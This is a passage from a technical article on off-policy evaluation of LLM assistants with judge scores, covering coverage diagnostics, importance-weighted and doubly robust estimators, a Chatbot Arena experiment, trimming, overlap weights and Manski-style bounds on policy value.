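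The threshold is far too lenient as a check on coverage. If a share p of the new outputs falls in bins that contain no reference outputs, the affinity can't exceed √(1 − p), and it reaches that value when the remaining outputs are distributed like the reference ones. The affinity can therefore be 0.85 even when nearly 28% of the new outputs (1 − 0.85²) fall in bins with no reference outputs. Wide bins make the threshold even more lenient. With two bins, 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.60 to 1.00, the new assistant's affinity is 0.99, because the upper bin combines scores above 0.80 with labelled scores below 0.80.

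The affinity can also be low when coverage is fine. If all of a new policy's answers scored between 0.60 and 0.70, the affinity would be √0.22 = 0.47, which Landesberg and Narayan would consider a severe mismatch. But that bin has 220 labels, enough to estimate the mean outcome with a standard error of 0.017. They chose the threshold for importance weighting, where a difference in shape does reduce precision. The same gate includes two other checks on weighting, effective sample size and target-typicality coverage. The thinly covered share is more useful for the plug-in estimate.

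### A classifier that tells the policies apart

Bins become impractical when the calibration has several inputs. Ten bins for each of three inputs make 1,000 cells, or one label per cell on average. The evaluator can instead collect equal numbers of labelled reference outputs and new outputs, train a classifier to predict which policy produced each output, and test it on held-out outputs. The classifier should use the same inputs as the calibration. If it were trained on the full text, it might distinguish the new assistant by its greeting, which is unrelated to whether the reference data has labels at the new policy's scores.

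The classifier's prediction e(x) estimates the probability that an output with inputs x comes from the new policy. This probability is φ in the overlap condition of the surrogate index. If the two samples are the same size, e(x) = 0.95 means that, among outputs with inputs similar to x, there are about 19 new outputs for each labelled one. If e(x) = 1, there are no labelled outputs with similar inputs.

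*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) connects the accuracy of such classifiers to *strict overlap*, which requires e(x) to stay between η and 1 − η for every x, for some fixed η above zero. Even the best classifier is then wrong with probability at least η at every x, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − η. If a classifier correctly identifies 90% of all outputs, strict overlap can't hold with any η above 0.10.

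Low accuracy, on the other hand, doesn't show that the new policy stays within the reference data. For the scores in the table, the best classifier picks whichever policy has the larger share in each bin. It is right only 65% of the time, even though e(x) is exactly 1 for 30% of the new answers. If only 5% of the new answers were out of range and the rest were distributed like the old ones, the best possible accuracy would be 52.5%, barely above chance. The share of new outputs for which e(x) is close to 1 is therefore a better measure to report. Values close to 0 are not a problem here, since they only mean that the old assistant wrote kinds of answers that the new one doesn't.

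These probabilities are estimates from a model. A logistic regression, for example, never returns exactly 1, and its predictions depend on the assumed formula where one policy has no outputs.

### Coverage of several inputs at once

Landesberg and Narayan define the out-of-range share for the score alone, although they recommend calibrating on both score and answer length. Suppose half of the old assistant's labelled answers are short and score about 0.50, and the other half are long and score about 0.70. Half of the new assistant's answers are long and score about 0.50, and the other half are short and score about 0.70. The score distribution is unchanged, so the out-of-range share is 0 and the affinity is 1. The length distribution is also unchanged, but no labelled answer has the same combination of score and length as any new answer.

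Industry tools can miss this too. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to decide when a proxy can stand in for the real outcome. To test whether the labelled data represent the target population, the package compares them one variable at a time, using the difference in means and the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. Both measures would be zero for the two assistants. A logistic regression on score and length would also fail to separate the assistants unless it included the product of score and length.

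King and Zeng offer a test that considers all the inputs together. The *convex hull* of the labelled data is the smallest convex region that contains them, which for two inputs is a polygon around the outermost points. A new output x lies inside if it is a weighted average of labelled outputs, that is, if there are weights λᵢ with

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

Suppose one labelled answer has a score of 0.40 and 100 words, a second has a score of 0.60 and 300 words, and a third has a score of 0.80 and 200 words. A new answer with a score of 0.60 and 200 words lies inside the reference data because it is the plain average of the three. A new answer with a score of 0.80 and 100 words lies outside, even though both values occur among the labelled answers. Any weighted average with a score of 0.80 must put all its weight on the third answer, which has 200 words.

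Computing the hull is infeasible with many inputs, because the number of its faces can grow like n^(k/2) for n observations and k inputs. With 1,000 labels and ten inputs, that is about 10¹⁵ faces. King and Zeng instead check only whether suitable weights exist for a given point. This is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve in seconds even with very many inputs.

For a single input, the convex hull is just the range from minimum to maximum, and the test has the same weaknesses in higher dimensions. A stray label enlarges the hull, and there may be large empty regions inside it. King and Zeng therefore also measure how close the data are to the new point. They take the difference on each input as a fraction of that input's range, and average these fractions:

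G² = (1/K) × Σ |x_k − y_k| / r_k,

where K is the number of inputs and r_k is the range of input k. If labelled scores span 0.60 and lengths span 500 words, two answers that differ by 0.06 in score and by 100 words are (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 apart. As a rule of thumb, they count the observations that are closer to the new point than roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. In a dataset on countries, they asked what would have happened if Hungary had become a full democracy in 1989, and about 25% of the observations were that close. For Saudi Arabia becoming one in 1996, there were essentially none.

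Coverage gets harder with each added input. If 20 independent inputs each have 5% of the new outputs out of range, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the outputs are within range on all 20, and fewer still lie inside the hull. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of patients with severe sepsis, notes that the hull criterion is hard to satisfy even with a moderate number of variables. The hull test can also be too strict. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, concede to critics that their measures may be too conservative if the researcher's assumptions about the data are correct, although those assumptions can't be confirmed from the data.

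D'Amour and colleagues show that the difficulty isn't specific to the convex hull. They prove that strict overlap limits how far the means of the inputs can differ between the two groups. With equal samples, η = 0.10, and k uncorrelated inputs that each have a standard deviation of 1, the average difference in means can be at most 2.67/√k. That is 0.84 standard deviations for ten inputs and 0.27 for a hundred. If two policies differ by half a standard deviation on average across a hundred such inputs, one could infer the source of some outputs with more than 90% certainty. More labels wouldn't help, since the result concerns the distributions rather than samples from them. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accordingly calls strict overlap a strong requirement in studies with many covariates.

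The limit is looser if the inputs are strongly correlated, as when a hundred measurements of a text mostly reflect a few traits such as length and formality. D'Amour and colleagues also note that having many inputs does no harm if a few features contain all the information about which group an observation belongs to, because overlap in those features then implies overlap in the full set. Length would be such a feature for the two assistants if, at any given length, the other inputs had the same distribution for both. An evaluator can also leave out inputs that separate the policies but don't help predict the outcome. For example, including a new greeting that affects neither the judge nor the customer would only make coverage worse.

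## Why reweighting the old data does not fill the gap

Statisticians call estimating one policy's value from another policy's records *off-policy evaluation*, and their standard tool is the importance weight described earlier. Weighting corrects for differences in how often the two policies produce an output, but only if the records include an outcome for that output. The records have no outcomes for the 30% of the new assistant's answers that score above 0.80.

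### Three estimators and the number each puts in the gap

For a single prompt, the new policy's value is the sum of π′(a) × E[Y | a] over all answers a. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a) turns this into an average over the old policy's answers:

V(π′) = Σ π₀(a) × [π′(a)/π₀(a)] × E[Y | a] = E[W × Y], with the outputs drawn from π₀.

The ratio W = π′(a)/π₀(a) is the importance weight. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) estimates the right-hand side by averaging W × Y over the labelled outputs. The ratio is defined only where π₀(a) is above zero. If the old policy never gives an output, the data has no row for it, and its term drops out of the sum.

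If the two assistants differ only in how often they earn each score, a labelled answer's weight is the share of the new assistant's answers in its score bin divided by the share of labelled answers in that bin. A labelled answer scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 gets 0.46/0.60 = 0.77, one between 0.40 and 0.50 gets 0.02/0.05 = 0.40, and those below 0.40 get zero. The weighted average is 0.42, which includes only the contribution of the in-range answers, so IPS in effect assigns an outcome of zero to every answer scoring above 0.80.

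The weights in this example average 0.70, but would average 1 with full support. *Self-normalised* weighting (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of outputs, which gives 0.42/0.70 = 0.60. This assumes the missing answers are as good as the average in-range answer.

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the plug-in estimate and corrects it with weighted errors of the calibration:

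V̂_DR = average of f(S) over the new outputs + average of W × (Y − f(S)) over the labelled outputs.

If the weights are right, the second term equals the calibration's mean error under the new policy and cancels it. If the calibration is right at every score, the errors average to zero whatever the weights are. Either condition is enough, hence the name. Above 0.80, however, there are no errors to weight, and nobody has checked f. The correction can fix the calibration between 0.20 and 0.80, but it doesn't change the prediction for the remaining 30%.

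| Estimator | Mean outcome it implies above 0.80 | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0 | 0.42 |
| Self-normalised | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Doubly robust, flat calibration | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The true value is 0.66 in one of the two worlds described earlier and 0.54 in the other, but all three estimators produce the same estimate in both.

Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, point out that all three kinds of estimator need output support. They offer a way around this for decision rules. If the difference in mean outcome between any two actions is the same for everyone, an analyst can estimate it from people near the boundary where the old rule switches from one action to the other. They applied the method to coupons at the online marketplace Mercari, whose rule always gave a coupon to some customers and never to others.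 But the method still requires each action to occur somewhere in the records, and answers scoring above 0.80 don't occur there.

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make an estimate noisier, because a few outputs then dominate the average. The *effective sample size* expresses the loss as a number of equally weighted observations:

ESS = (ΣW)² / ΣW².

The effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal and 1 if one output has all the weight. For the two assistants it is 948 out of 1,000. The missing 30% does not lower it, because the formula uses only labelled outputs, whose weights are fairly even. The average raw weight of 0.70 is more informative here, because its shortfall from 1 is exactly the out-of-support mass. Self-normalising, or rescaling the weights to average 1, removes this information.

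Weights usually vary far more across whole texts than across score bins. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. *VESPO* (2026), a method for training language models on outputs from an older version, notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 per token and the tokens are independent, the squared weight of a 200-token answer averages 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The expected effective sample size is then about 1/17,000 of the number of records, so 5,000 records provide less information than one fresh output.

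A common remedy is *clipping*, which caps every weight at a limit M. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes this as accepting some bias in return for less variance. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues replace the plain average with one that is less sensitive to extreme values, and prove bounds on its bias and variance. Methods like these change how much each recorded outcome counts, which can help a lot when the records contain the relevant outputs.

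### A lower limit on the standard error

Landesberg and Narayan derive a limit on the precision of IPS when the old policy rarely produces what the new one typically produces. Let T be a set of prompts and answers that is typical of the new policy. It contains a share α of the new policy's outputs and a share β of the old policy's. Their *coverage-limited efficiency* bound is

standard error ≥ (σ × α / √(βn)) × √(1 + χ²),

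where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any fixed prompt and answer in T, and χ² measures how unevenly the weights are spread within T.

The derivation takes four steps. IPS averages n independent terms W × Y, so its variance is Var(WY)/n. Part of Var(WY) comes from differences between answers and part from noise in the outcome of a given answer. Dropping the first part leaves

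Var(WY) ≥ E[W² × Var(Y | x, a)].

Counting only the outputs in T, where the outcome's variance is at least σ², gives Var(WY) ≥ σ² × E[W² × 1_T], where 1_T is 1 inside T and 0 outside. Finally, the old outputs in T have an average weight of α/β, since a share β of the old outputs must represent a share α of the new ones. Their mean squared weight is (α/β)² × (1 + χ²), with χ² the variance of the weights in T divided by their squared mean. Multiplying by β, the chance of landing in T at all, gives

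E[W² × 1_T] = (α²/β) × (1 + χ²),

and dividing by n and taking the square root yields the bound.

Suppose σ = 0.3, α = 0.9, β = 0.01, n = 5,000 and χ² = 0. Only about 50 of the 5,000 old outputs lie in T, and they have to represent 90% of the new policy's outputs, so the standard error is at least 0.3 × 0.9/√50 = 0.038. If the team instead labelled 5,000 fresh outputs of the new policy, outcome noise of the same size would produce a standard error of 0.3/√5,000 = 0.004. To match that with old outputs, the team would need about 81 times as many, or 405,000.

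The bound assumes that the old policy can produce everything in T. As β shrinks towards zero, the bound goes to infinity, but the standard error that software reports does not. If β is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 old outputs has a 61% chance of containing no outputs from T. The software then computes a standard error from outputs outside T alone, and that standard error may well be small.

The bound also applies only to the true weights. Setting every weight to 1 gets below it, although Landesberg and Narayan write that no adjustment of the weights can. The estimate is then the old policy's average outcome, which is precise but does not depend on the new policy. Adjusted weights can get below the bound by becoming biased, and they probably did so in Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment.

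### The Arena experiment

Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 estimators on the same 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 again provided the labels. Five policies answered every prompt: the reference policy, Llama 3.3 70B; a clone of it with a different random seed; the same model with a prompt about choosing among parallel universes; the larger Llama 3.1 405B; and a policy told to confuse and mislead the user. They ran each estimator at every combination of five sample sizes, five shares of labelled outputs and 50 random seeds, for 16,250 runs in total.

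To obtain the weights, the researchers used *teacher forcing*, which means feeding a recorded answer to a model and reading the probability it assigns to each token. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't offer this for their chat models. Among services hosting open models, the researchers found only Fireworks AI reliable enough.

The raw weights were extremely uneven, spanning about 130 orders of magnitude for the larger Llama model. The researchers *stabilised* them by fitting rising and falling curves of the weight against the judge's score, mixing these with a constant weight of 1 to minimise the estimate's variance, and rescaling the result to average 1. For the three policies that really differed from the reference, this raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the outputs to over 80%.

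| Estimator | Typical error | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, score only | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Plug-in, score and length | 0.026 | 94.4% |
| Self-normalised, raw weights | 0.160 | 38.3% |
| IPS, stabilised weights | 0.025 | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 0.046 | 78.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised, score and length | 0.026 | 94.1% |

The rankings include the unhelpful policy, but the errors are calculated without it. IPS with stabilised weights ranked the policies no better than guessing, which would put half of the pairs in the right order. Its typical error was still almost as small as the plug-in estimate's.

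Nearly equal weights explain both results. When the weights average 1, the weighted mean of the calibrated scores differs from their plain mean by the covariance between weight and score. That covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the calibrated scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimate could move at most 0.022 away from the reference policy's mean. Every policy then gets almost the same estimate, and small chance differences decide the ranking. The error stays small as long as the policies' true values are close, which was probably the case once the unhelpful policy was left out.

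Doubly robust estimation did no better than the plug-in estimate, which Landesberg and Narayan attribute to poor overlap. Their implementation alone may explain this. Its correction term compares the calibration fitted to all the labels with versions fitted to part of them, rather than comparing labels with predictions. Those calibrations should differ little almost everywhere, so with stabilised weights the estimator would stay close to the plug-in estimate however good the overlap was.

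### Poor coverage or faulty probabilities

Landesberg and Narayan use their bound to explain why IPS fails. For each answer, they average −log π′ over its tokens, which gives a low value when the new policy assigns those tokens high probability. T is the set of answers whose average is at or below the 90th percentile for the new policy's own answers, so α is 0.9 by construction. They estimate β by the *target-typicality coverage*, the share of old answers in T, and advise against IPS if it is below 70%.

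| New policy | Raw ESS | Stabilised ESS | Coverage β | α/√β | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Same model, new prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 |

The last column shows how much limited coverage inflates the standard error, according to the paper's analysis. The paper gives no formula for this factor. If it is the product of the bound's two terms, α/√β and √(1 + χ²), coverage contributes little. With 49% coverage, α/√β is only 1.3, so the mismatch within T would have to account for a factor of 47. It would have to account for a factor of about 12 for the larger model and about 21 for the unhelpful policy. Among these three policies, the reported factor rises with coverage, although the coverage term falls.

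The 70% threshold has the same weakness. At 70% coverage, α/√β is 1.08, so coverage alone would widen the standard error by 8%. Low coverage may still be a useful warning that two policies produce different text. But judging by these numbers, the problem seems to have come mainly from the weights within T, which depend on the measured probabilities.

The clone shows that these probabilities were unreliable. It was the same model with the same prompt, so every weight should have been exactly 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to variation in the hosting service's calculations and to rounding errors that add up over many tokens. If the errors in the log weights follow a normal distribution, 26% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a weight would typically be wrong by a factor of three.

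Errors of that size can't fully explain the low effective sample sizes. If they were independent of the true weights and equally large for the other policies, they would cut the effective sample size to about a quarter of what it should be. The new prompt's 0.6% would then be about 2.3% without them, or 114 of the 4,961 answers, which is still very low. But the errors may have been larger for the other policies. With the clone, one model supplies both probabilities, so any consistent mistake, such as a wrongly formatted prompt, cancels in the ratio, but it may not cancel when the new policy uses a different model.

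Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot cleanly separate the two causes, but they argue that if faulty probabilities were the only problem, stabilising the weights should have improved the ranking more. This argument is weak because stabilising flattens the weights regardless of what made them uneven, and flat weights produce poor rankings anyway.

Another objection to using the bound here is that its σ measures only the noise left in the averaged quantity once the prompt and answer are known. In the Arena experiment, IPS averaged calibrated judge scores rather than labels, and the judge ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same response every time. The noise in a given answer's score was therefore close to zero, and so was the bound. The imprecision of IPS must have come mostly from differences between answers, which the derivation leaves out.

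### A simulation with exact weights

To rule out faulty probabilities, Landesberg and Narayan ran a simulation in which they knew the weights exactly. The reference policy drew 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a few tokens much more common than the rest. The new policies slightly, moderately or strongly favoured higher-reward tokens. For the moderate and strong shifts, coverage fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, and IPS's typical error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. With the slight shift, coverage stayed above 70% beyond 100 tokens and IPS remained closer to the plug-in estimate. The plug-in estimate's error was about 0.01 at every length.

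Long texts can therefore ruin IPS even when every probability is right. But the outcome in this simulation depended only on the first token, plus noise. The other tokens, up to 399 per text, made the weight more variable without adding any information about the outcome. An analyst who knew this could weight each text by the probability ratio for its first token alone. The estimate would still be unbiased, and its error wouldn't grow with text length. The simulation is therefore a good argument against weighting whole texts when only part of the text matters, but a weaker one against weighting in general.

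The simulated collapse of coverage also does not match the Arena results, where coverage was between 19% and 49% for the policies that differed from the reference. The simulated tokens were independent draws from one fixed distribution, so long texts from the same policy all have almost the same average surprise, and even similar policies become easy to tell apart. Real answers to different prompts vary much more in average surprise, which probably keeps more of the old answers inside T.

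### Where reweighting works

Reweighting is most reliable when the two policies are almost the same, as they normally are in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores given to its own outputs. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that the version generating the outputs and the version being trained inevitably drift apart, and that importance weights correct for the difference. Even when the policies are this similar, *VESPO* calls unmodified weights for whole texts impractical. It mentions using the geometric mean of the token ratios instead, which is much more stable but no longer corrects exactly.

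Reweighting also works when the policy chooses among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates rules for which tool and which style a health-coaching assistant should use in each turn. The weights depend only on these two choices, not on the wording that follows. The researchers clipped weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached that limit, which is a good sign for the variance. The weights may still be wrong, because the researchers had to estimate the old system's probabilities with a model. For the choice of tool, those estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

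A third option is to compute the weights from a summary of the text, such as the judge's score. Averaging the text weights of all answers with the same score gives p(s | π′)/p(s | π₀), the ratio of the two policies' score distributions. A team that has scored fresh outputs can estimate this ratio by counting, as in the example at the start of this section, without token probabilities. However, it has to assume that the average outcome at each score is the same for both policies.

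With score bins, reweighting gives the same result as the plug-in estimate. Bin b holds a share p_b(π₀) of the labels, and each label's outcome is multiplied by the weight p_b(π′)/p_b(π₀). The bin therefore contributes p_b(π′) times its average outcome, as it would if the team had used the bin averages as the calibration. Both methods therefore have the same gap above 0.80.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses an *embedding* as the summary, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. In a simulation with little overlap, the density ratios were almost all near zero, so the correction term of a doubly robust estimator nearly vanished. The paper's method instead computes this correction with weights that make the labelled outputs resemble the new ones at the lowest *transport cost*, the total distance the new outputs would have to move to become labelled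 ones. In the paper's experiments, this gave smaller errors than the alternatives, including *prediction-powered inference*, which gives every labelled error the same weight.

Because the weights can take any value, the solution with the smallest total distance matches each new output to the nearest labelled one, however far away it is. If the team used only the score as the summary, all 600 new answers above 0.80 would go to the one labelled answer with the highest score. That label would get about 30% of the total weight. With a standard deviation of 0.25, its outcome alone would add 0.075 to the standard error, and it would still provide no information about answers scoring 0.90. The guarantees that Xiang and colleagues prove require either the predictions or the reweighted distribution to converge to the right target, and no weights can make the reweighted distribution do so beyond the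 labelled range.

### Density ratios for calibrating a judge

When the probabilities of the outputs are unknown, an evaluator can estimate the weights with the kind of classifier described in the previous section. For an output with features z and a classifier prediction of e(z), the estimated weight is

w(z) = (n_old/n_new) × e(z)/(1 − e(z)),

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of outputs used to train the classifier. With equal numbers, the weight is simply e(z)/(1 − e(z)), which should be infinite where only the new policy has outputs.

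Researchers use such weights to put intervals around a judge's scores with *conformal prediction*. The basic method measures how far each prediction was from its label. It then finds the error that, for example, 90% of the labelled outputs don't exceed, and uses it as the half-width of every new interval. This works if the labelled and new outputs come from the same distribution. If they don't, a weighted version weights each labelled error by w(z). *CoFact* keeps re-estimating these weights as the inputs change, to control how often a language model's statements are false.

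The weighted method guards against missing labels by treating the new output as one more observation with an infinite error and the weight w(z). Suppose the labelled outputs have a total weight of 200 and the team wants 90% intervals. A new output with a weight above about 22 then makes up more than 10% of the total, so the half-width becomes infinite and the interval covers the whole scale from 0 to 1. That is the right result for an output unlike anything labelled, but it happens only if the classifier returns a probability of at least 0.96. If the classifier returns 0.90 for an answer scoring above 0.80, the weight is only 9, and the interval may be as narrow as for any other answer. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, warn that weighted intervals can contain the truth much less often than intended if the true ratio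 has no upper limit or the analyst has to estimate it from data.

Estimating the weights from full texts causes the opposite problem. If a classifier recognises the new policy by a feature like the greeting mentioned earlier, almost all the labelled outputs get weights near zero. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* explains this failure theoretically as information overload. Its method reduces each text to a few features that explain the judge's errors and estimates the weights from those. In the paper's tests, the resulting intervals came closer to the intended coverage when the evaluated model, the way it responded or the topic changed.

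*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method while training a language model. It labels the initial model's outputs once and re-estimates the weights at every step as the model changes. The method assumes that outcomes for the same features stay about the same as the model changes, and that every combination of features the current model produces also occurs among the initial model's outputs. Each training step makes the second assumption harder to satisfy, because it pushes the model towards outputs that the judge rates highly, and the initial model may have produced few or none of those.

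## Restricting the estimate to the overlap and bounding the rest

Without labels above a score of 0.80, the team can still evaluate the new assistant on a narrower population that the labels cover. It can also keep the original question and report a range of possible policy values.

### Trimming and overlap weights

Medical researchers often narrow the population when they compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Let e be a patient's probability of getting the drug, given characteristics recorded beforehand. Among patients with an e of 0.99, only about one in 100 is untreated, so the comparison rests on very few people. *Trimming* leaves out patients whose e is close to 0 or 1. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, worked out which subsample gives the most precise estimate of the average effect. They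 found that dropping everyone whose e is below 0.1 or above 0.9 is a good approximation for a wide range of distributions.

The rule follows from how much each patient adds to the variance. Among n similar patients, about ne are treated and n(1 − e) are not. If all outcomes have the same variance σ², the difference between the two group averages has variance

σ²/(ne) + σ²/(n(1 − e)) = σ²/(n × e(1 − e)).

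For a mixed sample of N patients, the variance of the average effect is σ² × C/N², where C is the sum of 1/(e(1 − e)) over all of them. Adding a patient increases both C and N. The variance falls only if the patient's own 1/(e(1 − e)) is less than about twice the average in the sample. The best cut-off a therefore satisfies

1/(a(1 − a)) = 2 × the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) among the patients kept.

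Since 1/(e(1 − e)) is always at least 4, the limit is at least 8, and patients with e between 0.15 and 0.85 always stay in. If e is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best cut-off is almost exactly 0.10.

In 2018, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky proposed a smoother alternative called *overlap weights*, which give each treated patient a weight of 1 − e and each untreated patient a weight of e. A group's influence is proportional to its size times e(1 − e), which falls to zero as e approaches 0 or 1. If all outcomes are equally noisy, no other weighting of the groups gives a more precise estimate of an average effect.

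The following illustrative trial has 1,000 patients and outcomes between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group.

| Patients | e | True effect | Share of all patients | Share after trimming | Share with overlap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.20 | 0.02 | 50% | 62.5% | 51% |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30% | 37.5% | 48% |
| Severe | 0.99 | 0.30 | 20% | 0% | 1% |
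| **Average effect** | | | **0.100** | **0.050** | **0.062** |
| **Standard error** | | | **0.039** | **0.021** | **0.020** |

Only two of the 200 severe patients went untreated, which accounts for about 80% of the variance of the full-sample estimate. Trimming and overlap weighting both nearly halve the standard error by averaging over different populations. The trimmed result of 0.050 is right for mild and moderate patients, and the overlap-weighted result of 0.062 for a hypothetical population in which 1% of patients are severe. Neither estimates the effect on all patients, which is twice the trimmed result because the drug helps severe patients most.

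A study's *estimand* is the quantity it sets out to estimate. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) were open about changing theirs. They titled an earlier version of their paper *Moving the Goalposts*, with a subtitle about addressing limited overlap "by Changing the Estimand". Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) see this change as a limitation of both trimming and down-weighting, because the result may not represent the population that policymakers care about.

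A report on a trimmed sample should therefore describe whom the result applies to in words a decision-maker can use, such as "patients with mild or moderate illness", and not just "patients with e between 0.1 and 0.9". It should also give the share of the population left out and compare the recorded characteristics of those left out with those of the people kept. Overlap weights don't exclude anyone outright, so the closest equivalent is a table like the one above, showing the make-up of the population before and after weighting.

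### Dropping answers by their score

When two policies overlap too little, Landesberg and Narayan recommend overlap weights or "cohort restriction". The obvious restriction for the two assistants, keeping only answers that score between 0.20 and 0.80, selects on a consequence of the policy, because an answer's score depends on which assistant wrote it. A patient's illness, in contrast, comes before the prescription. After this restriction, the two assistants' remaining answers may respond to quite different questions.

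Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, the old assistant's answers score 0.70 and have an outcome of 0.60, while the new assistant's answers score 0.90 and have an outcome of 0.90. On hard questions, both assistants' answers score 0.60 and have an outcome of 0.50. The new assistant is never worse, and it raises the average outcome from 0.55 to 0.70. If the team drops all answers scoring above 0.80, the new assistant is left with only its answers to hard questions, which average 0.50. The old assistant loses no answers and still averages 0.55, so the new assistant appears to be 0.05 worse when it is actually 0.15 better.

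Overlap weights computed from the score are even less useful, because they make the estimated difference between the assistants exactly zero, no matter how much better one of them is. The weights give both assistants the same distribution of scores, and the calibration predicts the same outcome for the same score.

The team could instead drop a question for both assistants whenever the new answer scores above 0.80. Both assistants are then compared on the same questions, but which questions remain depends on how the new answer happened to score. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, half of the new assistant's answers score 0.90 and have an outcome of 0.90, while the other half score 0.60 and have an outcome of 0.50. The old assistant's outcome is always 0.60. The new assistant is better on average, at 0.70, but these questions stay in the comparison only when its answer was poor, so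 the team sees an average outcome of 0.50 for the new assistant and 0.60 for the old one.

A score limit does correspond to a real policy if the company enforces it in use, for instance by redrawing any answer that scores above 0.80 until one scores lower. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study this kind of restriction for recommender systems. They set the probability of every action that the old policy never takes to zero and rescale the rest:

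π̄(a | x) = π′(a | x) / (1 − u(x)) for supported actions, and 0 otherwise,

where u(x) is the new policy's total probability of unsupported actions for input x. Old data can evaluate π̄, but π̄ is a different policy from π′. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that it can never choose the best action for an input if the old policy never took it there, even if the records contain many similar cases. The system must also work out what the old policy would have done every time it runs. With a judge, checking the limit is easy, but the company would be throwing away the answers that the judge likes best.

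Even then, the average of the trimmed answers isn't the value of the restricted policy, because trimming removes most of the weight from questions that often lead to high-scoring answers. With redrawing, every customer still gets an answer, so each question keeps its full weight.

### Dropping whole questions

The team avoids these problems if it chooses which questions to drop based only on the questions themselves, and drops the same ones for both assistants. In the running example, suppose 35% of questions are about account settings, and 80% of the new assistant's answers to them score above 0.80, compared with 3% of its answers to other questions. If the team leaves out account questions, it compares the two assistants on the same remaining 65% of questions, and the difference in their outcomes is an effect of the policy on that population.

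The rule may use the new assistant's scores, as long as the final rule depends only on the question. For example, the team can use 1,000 of the 2,000 questions to find the topics with many out-of-range answers, and estimate the policy value from the other 1,000. If it uses the same answers for both steps, the selection will again depend partly on luck, although this matters little for large topics. Because generating answers is cheap, the team could also have the new assistant answer each question several times, drop the questions whose answers are often out of range, and evaluate one fresh answer to each of the rest.

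Selecting questions by their probability of going to the new assistant, as Crump and colleagues' rule would, does not help here. Both assistants answer the same questions, so that probability is 0.5 for every question and the rule would keep them all. The overlap problem arises only once the assistants have written their answers.

The calibration may also need refitting, because a curve that is right on average over all questions can be too high for account questions and too low for the others. About 650 of the 1,000 labels are for those other questions, which is enough for a new fit.

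### The widest bounds

If the company wants to know the new assistant's value on all questions, it can ask how high or low that value could be. The new assistant's value is still 0.42 + 0.30 × μ_out, with μ_out the unknown mean outcome of its answers scoring above 0.80. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so

0.42 + 0.30 × 0 ≤ V(π′) ≤ 0.42 + 0.30 × 1,

which puts the policy value between 0.42 and 0.72. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind for treatment effects in 1990. Their width is the out-of-support mass times the range of the outcome.

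The lower bound of 0.42 equals the inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate from the previous section. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that IPS underestimates a policy's value by exactly the expected outcome of the unsupported actions. When outcomes can't be negative, IPS therefore gives the worst case. If outcomes ranged from −1 to 0, as they might for a measure of harm, omitting these actions would make IPS too optimistic.

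Sampling error adds little to an interval this wide. The two ends have standard errors of about 0.009 and 0.008, from the calibration and the estimate of the out-of-support mass. Imbens and Manski showed that when the bounds are far apart, extending each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96 gives 95% coverage of the true value, because the true value can't be near both ends at once. The interval is then about 0.40 to 0.73.

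Bounding the estimate and dropping questions work well together. Suppose the in-range answers have a mean outcome of 0.60 in both groups of questions, and the old assistant's values are 0.54 in the first group and 0.65 in the second.

| Questions | Share | Out of range | New assistant's value | Old assistant's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account settings | 35% | 80% | 0.12 to 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All others | 65% | 3% | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.54 |
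| All questions | 100% | 30% | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.58 |

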